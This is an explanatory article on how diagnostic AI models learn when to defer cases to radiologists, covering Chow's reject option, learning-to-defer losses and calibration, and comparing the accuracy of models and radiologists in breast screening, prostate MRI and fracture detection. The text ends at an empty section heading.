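# When a diagnostic model should defer to a radiologist, and whether the radiologist is the more reliable reader

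## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to defer to a radiologist?

Radiologists are physicians who read X-rays, ultrasound scans and other medical images to help diagnose disease. A diagnostic model is a program, now usually a neural network trained on many earlier images, that takes the same image and estimates what is wrong with the patient. Under deferral, the model decides some cases itself and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The aim is to give each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right.

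Radiology has adopted this kind of software more than any other part of medicine. Knowable Magazine reported that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), about three-quarters of them for radiology. The same article reports an average human error rate of 3 to 5 percent on diagnostic images. Radiologists also make mistakes, so deferring to one does not automatically make a case safer.

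### What a radiologist does and what a model returns

Naming the disease is only the last step of a radiologist's work. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* describes the usual order in breast imaging. The radiologist looks at the mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), has a technologist complete the set of images, decides whether the patient also needs an ultrasound, examines the ultrasound, sometimes checks it with a live scan, and then forms a diagnosis. The radiologist also considers the patient's age and history. In screening, the routine checking of people without symptoms, the radiologist decides only whether to call the patient back for further tests or report the mammogram as normal.

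Models return less than this, and their output varies by product. Vara, a Berlin company that makes software for breast screening, distinguishes two established kinds of product. Computer-aided detection, on the market since the early 2000s, marks a region for the radiologist to look at without grading how suspicious it is. Computer-aided diagnosis, which spread with deep learning about a decade ago, also grades the suspicion. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reproduced a mammogram on which a model had outlined three regions, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Three years of follow-up confirmed that the woman was healthy. Six of the ten human readers who looked at her images without the model had also marked something for recall.

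For chest X-rays, diagnostic models often output a list of findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart, with a probability for each. The company Aidoc is developing a feature that drafts a preliminary report covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026).

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. The mammogram just described leads to a recall if the threshold is 30%, but not if it is 40%.

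### Four ways to divide the work

The oldest arrangement is unassisted reading, in which a clinician makes the diagnosis without seeing any model output. Some European screening programmes use a form of it called double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes double reading as a way to find more cancers that requires twice the labour.

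In assisted reading, the clinician still diagnoses every case, but with access to the model's output. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes between software that works as a concurrent reader and software that works as a second reader. A concurrent reader shows its results while the radiologist interprets the scan, and a second reader shows them only after the radiologist has finished.

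In autonomous reading, the model reads the case without any clinician involved. Vara names IDx-DR, which checks the retina for diabetic damage, as the first such product in diagnostic imaging.

A model that defers switches between these arrangements from case to case. The idea of training a model to defer goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which describes a two-stage system. The model either makes a prediction, which stands, or outputs "PASS", and a human decides. The paper assumes that the human may have information the model lacks, such as the result of an extra test, but may also be biased or inconsistent. Both assumptions fit a radiologist reasonably well.

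The rejector is the part of the system that chooses whether the model or a radiologist decides a case. It can be as simple as a cut-off on the model's score, or it can be a second model trained on past readings. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained only the rejector and left the diagnostic model unchanged. This suits hospitals, which often buy diagnostic models they are not allowed to alter. Their rejector could leave a case to the model, send it to an unaided radiologist, or send it to a radiologist with guidance from the model, such as a suggested label and a confidence level.

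Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue for a similar split in an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises. Under what they call case allocation, software handles some cases alone, a radiologist handles others, and both handle the rest. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a later keynote in which Rajpurkar proposed that AI read the cases on which it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the model's output only when they are unsure.

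In September 2026 the company Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. All other exams still go to at least one radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The software therefore acts autonomously on clearly normal exams and defers to radiologists on the rest. A monitoring system also tracks each screening site and returns the whole site to full radiologist reading if its performance signals leave set limits. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the product immediately. Oxipit sells comparable software that clears normal chest X-rays from the radiologist's worklist, according to *AI in Practice*, a webinar announcement from the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.

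### Triage that only reorders the worklist

Vara's name for its product, "autonomous triage", is unfortunate because triage software does much less under American regulation. It looks for time-sensitive findings and alerts a clinician that an urgent image is waiting. Under the US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and does not point to any location in the image. Standard care remains the default for every case, according to the Federal Register (2020). The FDA adds that the device passes on nothing from its image analysis beyond the triage and the notification.

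The easiest way to tell triage from deferral is to ask whether a clinician will eventually read every image. If so, the software changes the order in which images are read, and a missed finding delays the diagnosis because the image waits its normal turn. Under deferral, if the model wrongly keeps a case and reports it as normal, there may be no later reading to catch the mistake.

### How to score a reader

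The same five terms apply to a model and to a radiologist. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | What a study counts as the correct diagnosis | Biopsies find cancer in 12 of 100 lumps, so the study counts 12 cancers |
| Sensitivity | The share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive | 50 patients have cancer and the reader flags 45 of them: 90% |
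| Specificity | The share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative | 950 patients are healthy and the reader clears 855 of them: 90% |
| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The probability that the reader ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one | In 93 of 100 such pairs the diseased case gets the higher score: 0.93 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 200 cases with a stated risk of 10%, about 20 have the disease |

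Everything else in the table depends on the reference standard, which varies between studies. It may be a biopsy, follow-up to see whether disease appears, or the judgment of an expert panel. If a panel of three radiologists votes two to one for pneumonia, a reader who sides with the minority counts as wrong, even if the minority was right. Yao and Chae discuss a Norwegian evaluation of a commercial model on 30,724 breast screening exams, in which the AUC was 0.93. The reference standard included both the cancers found at screening and the "interval" cancers found between screening rounds. Without the interval cancers, an exam with a tumour that every radiologist had overlooked would count as healthy, and a model that flagged the tumour would be scored as giving a false positive.

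Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold because it measures how well the model ranks cases by risk, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. It can therefore miss calibration errors that matter for deferral. If a model's predicted risks are all half the true ones, the ranking and the AUC are unchanged, but the calibration is poor. A model that reports every case with a predicted risk below 2% as normal would then do so for some patients whose true risk is almost 4%.

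Accuracy, the share of cases a reader gets right, is the simplest score and the easiest to misread. According to Vara, about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be about 97% accurate but find no cancers. Accuracy also gives a missed tumour and a false alarm the same weight, though patients would not. Despite these limits, it is still the clearest measure for showing how deferral can help.

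### Complementarity

A human and a model are complementary when together they are more accurate than either alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write this as two conditions: the final decisions must be better than the human's and better than the AI's. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experimental study of human-AI teams, pointed out that earlier gains from AI explanations had appeared only where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best team. In such a setting the human improves, but the second condition fails, and leaving the human out would give better decisions.

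Take 100 invented cases that a model and a radiologist have both read separately:

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The model reads 90 of the 100 cases correctly, and the radiologist reads 86 correctly. A perfect router, meaning a rejector that picks a correct reader whenever there is one, gets 96 right and fails only on the 4 cases that both get wrong. It gets 6 more cases right than the model alone because the radiologist is right on 6 of the model's 10 errors.

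Deferring to a radiologist improves accuracy only on cases that the model gets wrong and the radiologist gets right. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 cases right and the radiologist gets 86, missing the same 10 as the model plus 4 others. Even a router that always picks the better reader for each case then scores 90, so deferring is pointless. If the two never erred on the same case, that router would score 100. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz makes the same point in Knowable Magazine with a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. The radiologists will still find some of the 5% that the tool missed, so the tool's higher average does not determine who should read a given scan.

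In practice, the errors of clinicians and models overlap a good deal. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions in 504 video clips, first alone and then after seeing a real AI tool's answer. In about 10,600 readings, the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's were both right in 6,637, only the AI's was right in 1,078, only the endoscopist's in 1,494, and neither in 1,371. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong only about 660 times. Some clips were presumably hard for both. Even so, a perfect router would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI.

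The endoscopists reached 80% after seeing the AI's answer, which is complementarity, but by a different mechanism from deferral. Campagner and colleagues distinguish delegation, where one party's judgment becomes final, from integration, where someone combines two judgments. Integration can produce an answer that neither party gave at first, which a router that only picks between two existing answers cannot do. In 245 of the readings, the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong and the final decision was right, while in 173 the reverse happened.

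No actual rejector is perfect, because it has to choose before anyone knows the correct diagnosis. In the invented table, the model alone scores 90. Deferral adds one point for every deferred case that only the radiologist gets right and subtracts one for every deferred case that only the model gets right. Deferring half the cases at random would on average gain 3 points and lose 5, lowering the score to 88. A rejector can also capture none of the available gain. When Sun and colleagues tested ordinary deferral, without the guidance option, on chest X-rays that real radiologists had read, its best accuracy was 92.0%, the same as the model's alone.

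Deferral improves accuracy only if the radiologist is right more often than the model on the cases the rejector hands over. Overall scores don't show whether this is so, since the deferred cases are unlikely to be typical. Suppose the rejector hands over 20 of the 100 cases. Both readers are right on 9 of them, only the radiologist on 5, only the model on 2, and neither on 4. The radiologist gets 14 of the 20 right, or 70%, compared with the usual 86%. But the model would have got only 11 right, so deferral raises the system's total from 90 correct cases to 93. If the 5 and the 2 were swapped, deferral would lower the total to 87, even with the radiologist's overall accuracy unchanged.

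## How does a model learn which cases to defer?

The simplest rejector uses only the model's confidence in its own answer and defers the case when that confidence is low. This idea is decades older than learning to defer and still works well for many tasks. It fails when the cases that are hard for the model are even harder for the radiologist.

### The reject option

The reject option, which lets a model abstain instead of answering, goes back to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. The model assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and an abstention carries a fixed penalty c between 0 and 1. Under Chow's rule, which minimizes the expected penalty, the model answers if its chance of being wrong is below c and abstains otherwise. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues restate the rule in modern terms in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning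 to Defer to an Expert*. With c = 0.1, the model answers only if its leading diagnosis has a probability above 90%.

For a single finding that is either present or absent, the rule amounts to two thresholds on the model's score. With the same c, the software reports cases scoring below 10% as normal and those above 90% as diseased, and sends everything in between to the radiologist. Madras and colleagues point out that a developer can add such thresholds to a finished model without retraining it or using data on doctors.

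Using the same c for every case wrongly assumes that whoever takes over is equally good at all of them. Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which the second decision-maker has a constant loss. In their example, a model is very inaccurate on non-pigmented melanoma, a rare form of a skin cancer that is usually dark, so it defers on any lesion that might be one. If the doctor is even less accurate on these lesions, deferring makes the diagnoses worse, and the model should answer despite its low confidence. Conversely, if the doctor knows some illness very well, the model should defer on more of those cases than its own uncertainty would suggest. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

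Some invented numbers show how badly a confidence threshold can do here. Assume that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on each type of lesion:

| Lesion type | Number | Model right | Doctor right | Doctor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 800 | 96% | 92% | −4 points |
| Irregular pigmented lesion | 100 | 75% | 88% | +13 points |
| Non-pigmented lesion | 100 | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

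The model alone gets 903 of the 1,000 lesions right. Deferring cases below 80% confidence sends both unusual types to the doctor and raises the total only to 906, because the doctor does better than the model on the irregular lesions but worse on the non-pigmented ones, which cancels most of the gain. A threshold of 70% defers only the non-pigmented lesions and lowers the total to 893. The best policy is to defer only the irregular lesions, which gives 916. No confidence threshold can do that, because the model is less confident about the non-pigmented lesions than about the irregular ones.

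### When confidence is enough

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows when this problem goes away. It studies cascades, in which a small model hands difficult inputs to a larger, slower one, but the mathematics is the same if the second reader is a doctor. Cases can be ranked by the probability that the model is right, or by that probability minus the probability that the second reader is right. If the two rankings agree, a confidence threshold does as well as the best possible rule, whatever share of cases it defers.

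The rankings always agree if the doctor is equally accurate on every case. A doctor who was right on 85% of each lesion type would have the largest advantage on the non-pigmented lesions, where the model's confidence is lowest. The rankings can also agree if the doctor finds the same cases hard as the model does, as long as the doctor's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. If the doctor scored 92%, 85% and 75% on the three types, the advantages would be −4, +10 and +15 points, and ranking by confidence would still put the cases in the right order. That slower decline seems plausible for much of radiology, but nobody can check it from the model's scores alone.

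Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations where confidence does poorly. The first is when the second reader is a specialist who is excellent on some cases and poor on the rest, as in the melanoma example. The second is label noise. If the reference standard for some cases is close to random, neither reader can do better than chance, so deferring those cases wastes the second reader's time. The third is a change in the data between training and use, which may stop the model's confidence from tracking its accuracy. In all three, a rejector with training data on both readers did significantly better than confidence. They also report that confidence is highly competitive on many ordinary classification tasks, so a hospital should probably use it as the baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

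### The system loss and the best possible rule

Learning to defer replaces the fixed price of an abstention with the errors that the human actually makes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the formulation that most later work uses. For an image x, let r(x) be 1 if the rejector defers the case and 0 if the model keeps it. Let "model error" be 1 if the model's diagnosis differs from the reference standard and 0 if it matches, and define "radiologist error" in the same way. Then:

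system loss = average of (1 − r(x)) × model error + r(x) × radiologist error

Only one of the two errors counts in each case, so the system loss is just the error rate of the team.

To find the rule that minimises it, take all the images that look like x to the model. If the model keeps them, the best it can do is to give the most probable diagnosis, and it is then wrong with probability 1 minus the highest class probability. If it defers them, the team is wrong with probability 1 minus the chance that the radiologist is right. Comparing the two gives the optimal rule:

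defer if P(radiologist correct | x) ≥ the highest P(diagnosis | x)

Suppose that 62% of the patients whose X-rays look like x have fluid around the lung, and that radiologists read 70% of these X-rays correctly. The model's best answer is that there is fluid, which is wrong for 38% of these patients, so deferring to radiologists cuts the expected error from 38% to 30%. If radiologists read only 55% correctly, the model should read the X-rays itself, because its 38% error rate would still be lower than their 45%.

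This rule uses the true probabilities, which a model's scores only estimate. An overconfident model will keep cases it should defer. A model that a hospital has bought may not even give the most probable diagnosis. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, for such a fixed model, the right quantity to compare is the probability that the model's actual answer is correct.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) notes that an expert can outperform the ideal classifier only by having information the classifier lacks. For a radiologist, this might be the patient's history or an earlier scan. The image alone would not be enough, because the ideal classifier would already extract everything in it. Real models fall short of this ideal, so radiologists can also outperform them by reading the image better, but this advantage should shrink as models improve.

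### Estimating the two probabilities separately

The obvious way to apply the optimal rule is to train a classifier on the diagnoses, train a second model to predict whether the radiologist will be right, and defer whenever the radiologist's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag credit this method to Raghu and colleagues (2019) and agree that it is consistent, meaning roughly that it reaches the optimal rule given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

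They object that the classifier never adapts to the radiologist. A small network has limited capacity, and this method uses part of it on cases that the radiologist would have handled anyway. They construct an example with two groups of patients, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and a straight line can separate healthy from diseased only in the smaller one. A linear classifier trained on all the patients is fitted to both groups and separates healthy from diseased in neither. If it were trained together with the rejector, it could ignore the larger group and classify the smaller one correctly.

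### Training one network to diagnose and defer

Training the two together is hard because the system loss is a count of errors. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's weights by a small amount in whatever direction lowers the loss. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the error count, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count.

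Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating deferral as one more diagnosis. A network that distinguishes K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, and the extra one means "defer". The softmax function turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1, and the network takes whichever action has the largest share. Write s(y) for the share of the correct diagnosis and s(defer) for the share of deferral. For one training case,

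loss = −log s(y) − a × log s(defer)

where a is 1 if the radiologist read this case correctly and 0 otherwise.

The classification term, −log s(y), is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary classifiers. It is near 0 when the correct diagnosis has almost all of the share, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 0. The deferral term, −a × log s(defer), depends on the defer output's share in the same way if the radiologist was right, but it is 0 if the radiologist was wrong.

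Suppose the network's shares for a patient with pneumonia are 0.5 for pneumonia, 0.2 for normal and 0.3 for defer. If the radiologist missed the pneumonia, only the classification term counts, and the loss is 0.69. A training step then raises the output for pneumonia and lowers the other two. If the radiologist identified the pneumonia, the deferral term adds 1.20, for a total loss of about 1.90. The step then raises the output for defer and lowers the output for normal. Over many cases, the defer output therefore becomes high for the kinds of image that the radiologist tends to read correctly.

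The two terms share a fixed total, and the way the loss divides that total makes it consistent. Suppose the radiologist is right on a proportion q of the images that look like x. On average, the deferral term has weight q and each diagnosis has a weight equal to its probability, so the weights add up to 1 + q. A loss of this form is lowest when every share is proportional to its weight, so each diagnosis gets its probability divided by 1 + q, and deferral gets q divided by 1 + q. Since the denominators are the same, deferral has the largest share exactly when q exceeds the highest class probability, which is the optimal rule.

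If the probabilities are 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.4 for normal, and the radiologist is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.33 for pneumonia, 0.22 for normal and 0.44 for deferring, so the network defers. If the radiologist is right only half the time, the shares are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the network answers "pneumonia".

"Consistent" means that any function that minimises the surrogate loss also minimises the system loss. Consistency was an advance on earlier methods. Mozannar and Sontag show that a multiclass version of the loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent, and in their image experiments a model trained with it learned never to defer. But the guarantee covers only the exact minimum over every possible function, so it doesn't establish how well a particular network will perform after training on a few thousand X-rays.

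Their experiments give some idea of that, though nearly all of the experts are simulated. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the joint method beat the comparison of separate confidences by about 1 percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew half of the categories, it scored 70.1% against 62.3%. The two methods did about equally well at detecting hate speech. So joint training seems to help most when data are scarce, as they usually are with doctors' readings.

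The results that best match the theory depend on a weight, α, that Mozannar and Sontag allow on the classification term for cases the expert gets right. Setting α below 1 makes the network concentrate on the expert's mistakes. In 200 simulated versions of the two-group problem, joint training beat the separate method by 6.4 points with α set to 0, but only matched it with α set to 1. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is consistent only if α is 1, so the largest benefit of adapting to the expert came from a version without that guarantee.

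### Adding a rejector to a finished model

A hospital that isn't allowed to change its diagnostic model can still use two-stage deferral, which trains only the rejector. Mao, Mohri and colleagues argue for this approach in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, mainly because retraining a large model can take weeks or months. The rejector can be an extra output on the existing network or a separate function. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers both designs, calling the first "score-based" and the second "predictor-rejector".

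For each training case, the rejector needs the image, the model's answer, a radiologist's answer and the reference standard. Mao and colleagues propose a loss with a "keep" term, which counts if the model was right, and a "defer" term, weighted by 1 minus the cost of deferring. If that cost is just the radiologist's error, the defer term counts only when the radiologist was right.

With one radiologist, the choice between the model and the radiologist affects the number of errors only when exactly one of them is right. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025), which applies deferral to a different problem, shows that one can drop all other cases and train an ordinary yes-or-no classifier to predict which reader was right. Deferring when that reader is more likely to be the radiologist is equivalent to the optimal rule, because the cases both readers get right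 add equally to each one's probability of being right.

This simple classifier needs many double readings because it learns only from cases where exactly one reader was right. In the invented table of 100 cases in the previous section, the model alone was right on 10 cases and the radiologist alone on 6. A hospital that collected 1,000 double readings at those rates would have only 160 useful examples, 60 of them examples of when to defer. As both readers get better, useful cases become rarer.

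The radiologist's answer must also be independent of the reference standard. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chest X-ray whose label comes from a consensus of at least three radiologists, while the human reading comes from one radiologist who took no part in the consensus. If a hospital instead used its radiologists' original reports as both the label and the human reading, the radiologists would appear to be right every time, and a rejector trained on these data would learn that deferring is never a mistake.

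Readings of this kind are expensive, so Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to use fewer of them. They had human labels for 5,000 photographs and only the true category for another 50,000. They trained a model on the small set to predict whether the human would err, used its predictions to fill in the large set, and then trained the deferral system on both. The human and model together reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the method that compares separate confidences and 95.2% for the human alone. Each human label was drawn at random from those of about fifty crowdworkers per photograph, so the test is closer to real behaviour than most simulations, though still far from radiology.

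### Charging for the radiologist's time

So far, deferral has had a cost only when the radiologist makes a mistake. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that if each deferral also has a fixed cost c, the optimal rule is to defer only when the radiologist's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than c. A cost of 0.05 means that one reading counts as a twentieth of an error, so deferring 20 similar cases is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one error on balance.

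Few hospitals could say what their c is. A cap, such as "defer at most 20% of cases", may be easier to set, and Mozannar and colleagues include one in their formulation. Under mild assumptions the two approaches are equivalent, because every cap corresponds to some value of c. To apply the cap, the system ranks cases by the radiologist's estimated advantage over the model and defers from the top of the list until it reaches the cap or the radiologist has no estimated advantage on the remaining cases.

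Staffing varies, so it helps if the hospital can move the cap without training a new rejector. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives each case a single score, based on whether the case looks more like those the model handles well or those the expert handles well. To move the cap, the hospital changes only the threshold on that score. In the paper's experiments, performance held up at different deferral rates.

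A constant c is a simplification. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with limited capacity, for whom the cost of a deferral depends on the current state of the system. Deferring a borderline case to a radiologist delays other patients on a busy night, but not when the worklist is empty.

### Where training goes wrong

Consistent losses have other flaws, and much of the research since 2020 has tried to fix them. The first flaw to emerge was poor calibration. A hospital might want to know how likely the radiologist is to be right on a deferred case. Under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the estimate of that probability is the deferral share divided by 1 minus the deferral share. Verma and Nalisnick noticed that this estimate can exceed 100%. For example, a deferral share of 0.6 gives an estimate of 150%.

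With a simulated expert on CIFAR-10, 39.4% of the test images produced an estimate above 100%. Even after Verma and Nalisnick capped the estimates at 100%, they were off by 7.6 percentage points on average. Their own loss treats each diagnosis, and whether the radiologist is correct, as a separate yes-or-no question, which cut the average error to 3.0 points without lowering accuracy. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues later traced the fault to the symmetric way the original loss treats diagnoses and deferral, and proposed an asymmetric softmax loss that gives valid probabilities (*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, 2023).

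A badly calibrated system may still defer the right cases, because it only has to identify whether the model or the radiologist reads a larger share of similar cases correctly. If deferring has a cost c, however, the system must also estimate how much better the radiologist is, so its estimates of those shares have to be accurate.

Setting the cost c above zero causes a second problem, underfitting, in which the classifier fails to learn even its own training data. Narasimhan and colleagues showed that the loss then partly rewards wrong diagnoses. Suppose c = 0.1 and the expert always misreads an image whose diagnosis is certain. With two possible diagnoses, the ideal shares are 0.92 for the correct one and 0.08 for the other, which is harmless. With 100 possible diagnoses, they are 0.10 for the correct one and about 0.01 for each of the others, and a network with limited data can easily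 confuse such small numbers. The remedy is to train with a cost of zero and add the cost afterwards, either by adjusting the threshold or by retraining only the rejector. By this arithmetic, a model that checks for one finding at a time is at little risk of underfitting.

With several experts, though, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that it can occur even if deferral is free. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) attribute it to making diagnoses and experts compete for shares of a single total. They use one output head for the diagnosis and a separate one for each expert's chance of being right. This partly returns to the older method of estimating the two probabilities separately and comparing them.

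The third problem is computational. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear classifier with a linear rejector, and assumed that some such pair makes no errors. A perfect linear classifier is easy to find when there is no deferral, but they proved that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a classifier and rejector that together do noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP, which most theorists believe is false. This is a worst-case result, and real data may well be easier. But the earlier methods they tested, including the consistent losses, failed on a synthetic problem of this type.

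They offered two ways around it. One is an exact solver, which works for linear systems and moderately sized datasets. The other is a new surrogate loss that is "realizable-consistent", meaning that if some permitted pair makes no errors, minimising the loss will find such a pair. They could not tell whether this loss was also consistent in the usual sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) supplied a loss with both properties, and a year later Mao, Mohri and Zhong did the same for two-stage deferral in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*.

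It is unclear how much this progress would help a radiology department. No pair of readers is free of errors on real X-rays, so the conditions for the newer guarantee are never fully met. When Sun and colleagues trained rejectors on chest X-rays, an ordinary classification loss did better than the formal loss from the two-stage theory. Most of the theory also assumes that the expert's reliability never changes, according to Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* adds that deferral gets worse when the cases change after training. I can't rank these problems from my reading of the literature, but a better loss function would not remove any of them.

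### How much accuracy deferral adds

Whatever the training method, a short calculation gives the effect on accuracy. Let d be the share of cases that the rejector defers. The accuracy of the model alone is an average over the cases it would keep and the cases it would defer:

model accuracy = (1 − d) × model accuracy on kept cases + d × model accuracy on deferred cases

For the team, the radiologist's accuracy replaces the model's on the deferred cases:

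team accuracy = (1 − d) × model accuracy on kept cases + d × radiologist accuracy on deferred cases

The kept cases are the same in both lines, so they cancel on subtraction:

team accuracy = model accuracy + d × (radiologist accuracy − model accuracy, both on deferred cases)

If a model is 92% accurate overall and 70% accurate on the 20% of cases it defers, it would get 920 of 1,000 cases right by itself, including 140 of the 200 deferred ones. A radiologist who is right on 78% of the deferred cases would get 156 right, raising the team's total to 936, or 93.6%. One who is right on 65% would get 130 right, lowering the total to 910, or 91%. Deferring improves accuracy only if the radiologist is right on more than 70% of the deferred cases, which is the model's own accuracy on them.

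The formula does not include the radiologist's overall accuracy. The model's accuracy on the cases it keeps also does not show whether deferring helps. In this example, that accuracy is 97.5%, up from 92%, with either radiologist. Any rejector that removes difficult cases will produce a similar increase, whether or not the radiologist reads those cases better than the model.

To use the formula, a hospital needs enough deferred cases and a record of what the model would have answered on each. If it measures the radiologist's 78% on 200 cases, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the lower end of the range is only just above break-even.

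The same calculation works for sensitivity and specificity. The team's gain in sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the rejector defers, multiplied by the radiologist's sensitivity minus the model's on those deferred patients. Calculating the two separately is useful because a team can become more accurate overall by raising fewer false alarms while missing more disease.

All of this assumes that the radiologist's accuracy on the deferred cases is fixed, and it is usually measured in ordinary reading. The formula is correct only if deferral doesn't change that accuracy. Radiologists may read differently when they know the software has deferred a case and they see only difficult ones. In the example, the gain would become a loss if their accuracy fell from 78% to below 70%.

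## Is the radiologist more reliable than the model?

On average, the radiologist is often no more reliable than the model. In the best recent comparisons, specialised models read screening mammograms and prostate MRI scans about as well as individual radiologists, and sometimes better. General-purpose AI models still trail radiologists on hard cases, largely because they assign too much confidence to wrong answers. A hospital considering deferral also needs to know whether the radiologist or the model reads better when the model's confidence is low, and which is more often right when the two disagree. There is less evidence on both questions, and some of it goes against the assumption that the radiologist is the safer choice.

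### Specialised models

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test in breast screening. It compares the decisions of Google's mammography model with those the first human reader had made, using old exams from 115,973 women at five National Health Service screening services in the UK. Some of these services also use radiographers as readers, so the comparison is not purely with radiologists. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months, which covers cancers found at the screening itself, before the next one, or at the next one three years later.

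| | Model | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women with cancer flagged, per 1,000 screened | 9.33 | 7.54 |
| Women recalled | 6.5% | 5.5% |

The model flagged 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women, but also led to about 10 more recalls. Both sensitivities look low because the follow-up was long enough to include some tumours that were invisible or not yet there at the time of the mammogram. Google built the model and Google researchers co-wrote the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

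How well a model compares also depends on the radiologists it is compared with. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, a Korean comparison, the radiologists recalled 22.5% of women and the model 7.1%, with no significant difference in sensitivity. A model has much less room to improve on the British readers, who recalled 5.5%. Model performance also varies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools a decade of studies and reports an average AUC of about 0.89, but gives a range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new setting.

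The largest study of prostate MRI is SCARLET-1, published in *Radiology* in October 2026. The researchers trained its model on more than 18,000 scans and tested it on patients from three separate trials. In *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist*, Hall (2026) reports an AUC between 0.84 and 0.89. Among patients with suspected cancer, the model agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis 83.0% of the time, against 67.4% for radiologists. In a British screening group, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%.

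These gaps are less impressive than they look. According to the study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), the radiologists' figures are estimates for an "average radiologist", which the researchers derived from an earlier experiment in which 62 radiologists read 400 other scans. Another comparison, limited to patients with tissue results, was mixed. In a Swedish screening group, the model at a stricter threshold found 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists but more than doubled the unnecessary biopsies. In the British group, it cut unnecessary biopsies by 19% and found about as many cancers. The researchers conclude only that the model is comparable to routine radiology.

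*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) pooled 44 studies and found a sensitivity of 89% for models alone and 83% for unaided humans, with specificities of 92% and 93%. However, the model estimate used 29 sets of results and the human estimate only 7, so the two groups mostly did not read the same scans. Many studies also did not report how experienced the human readers were.

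### General-purpose models

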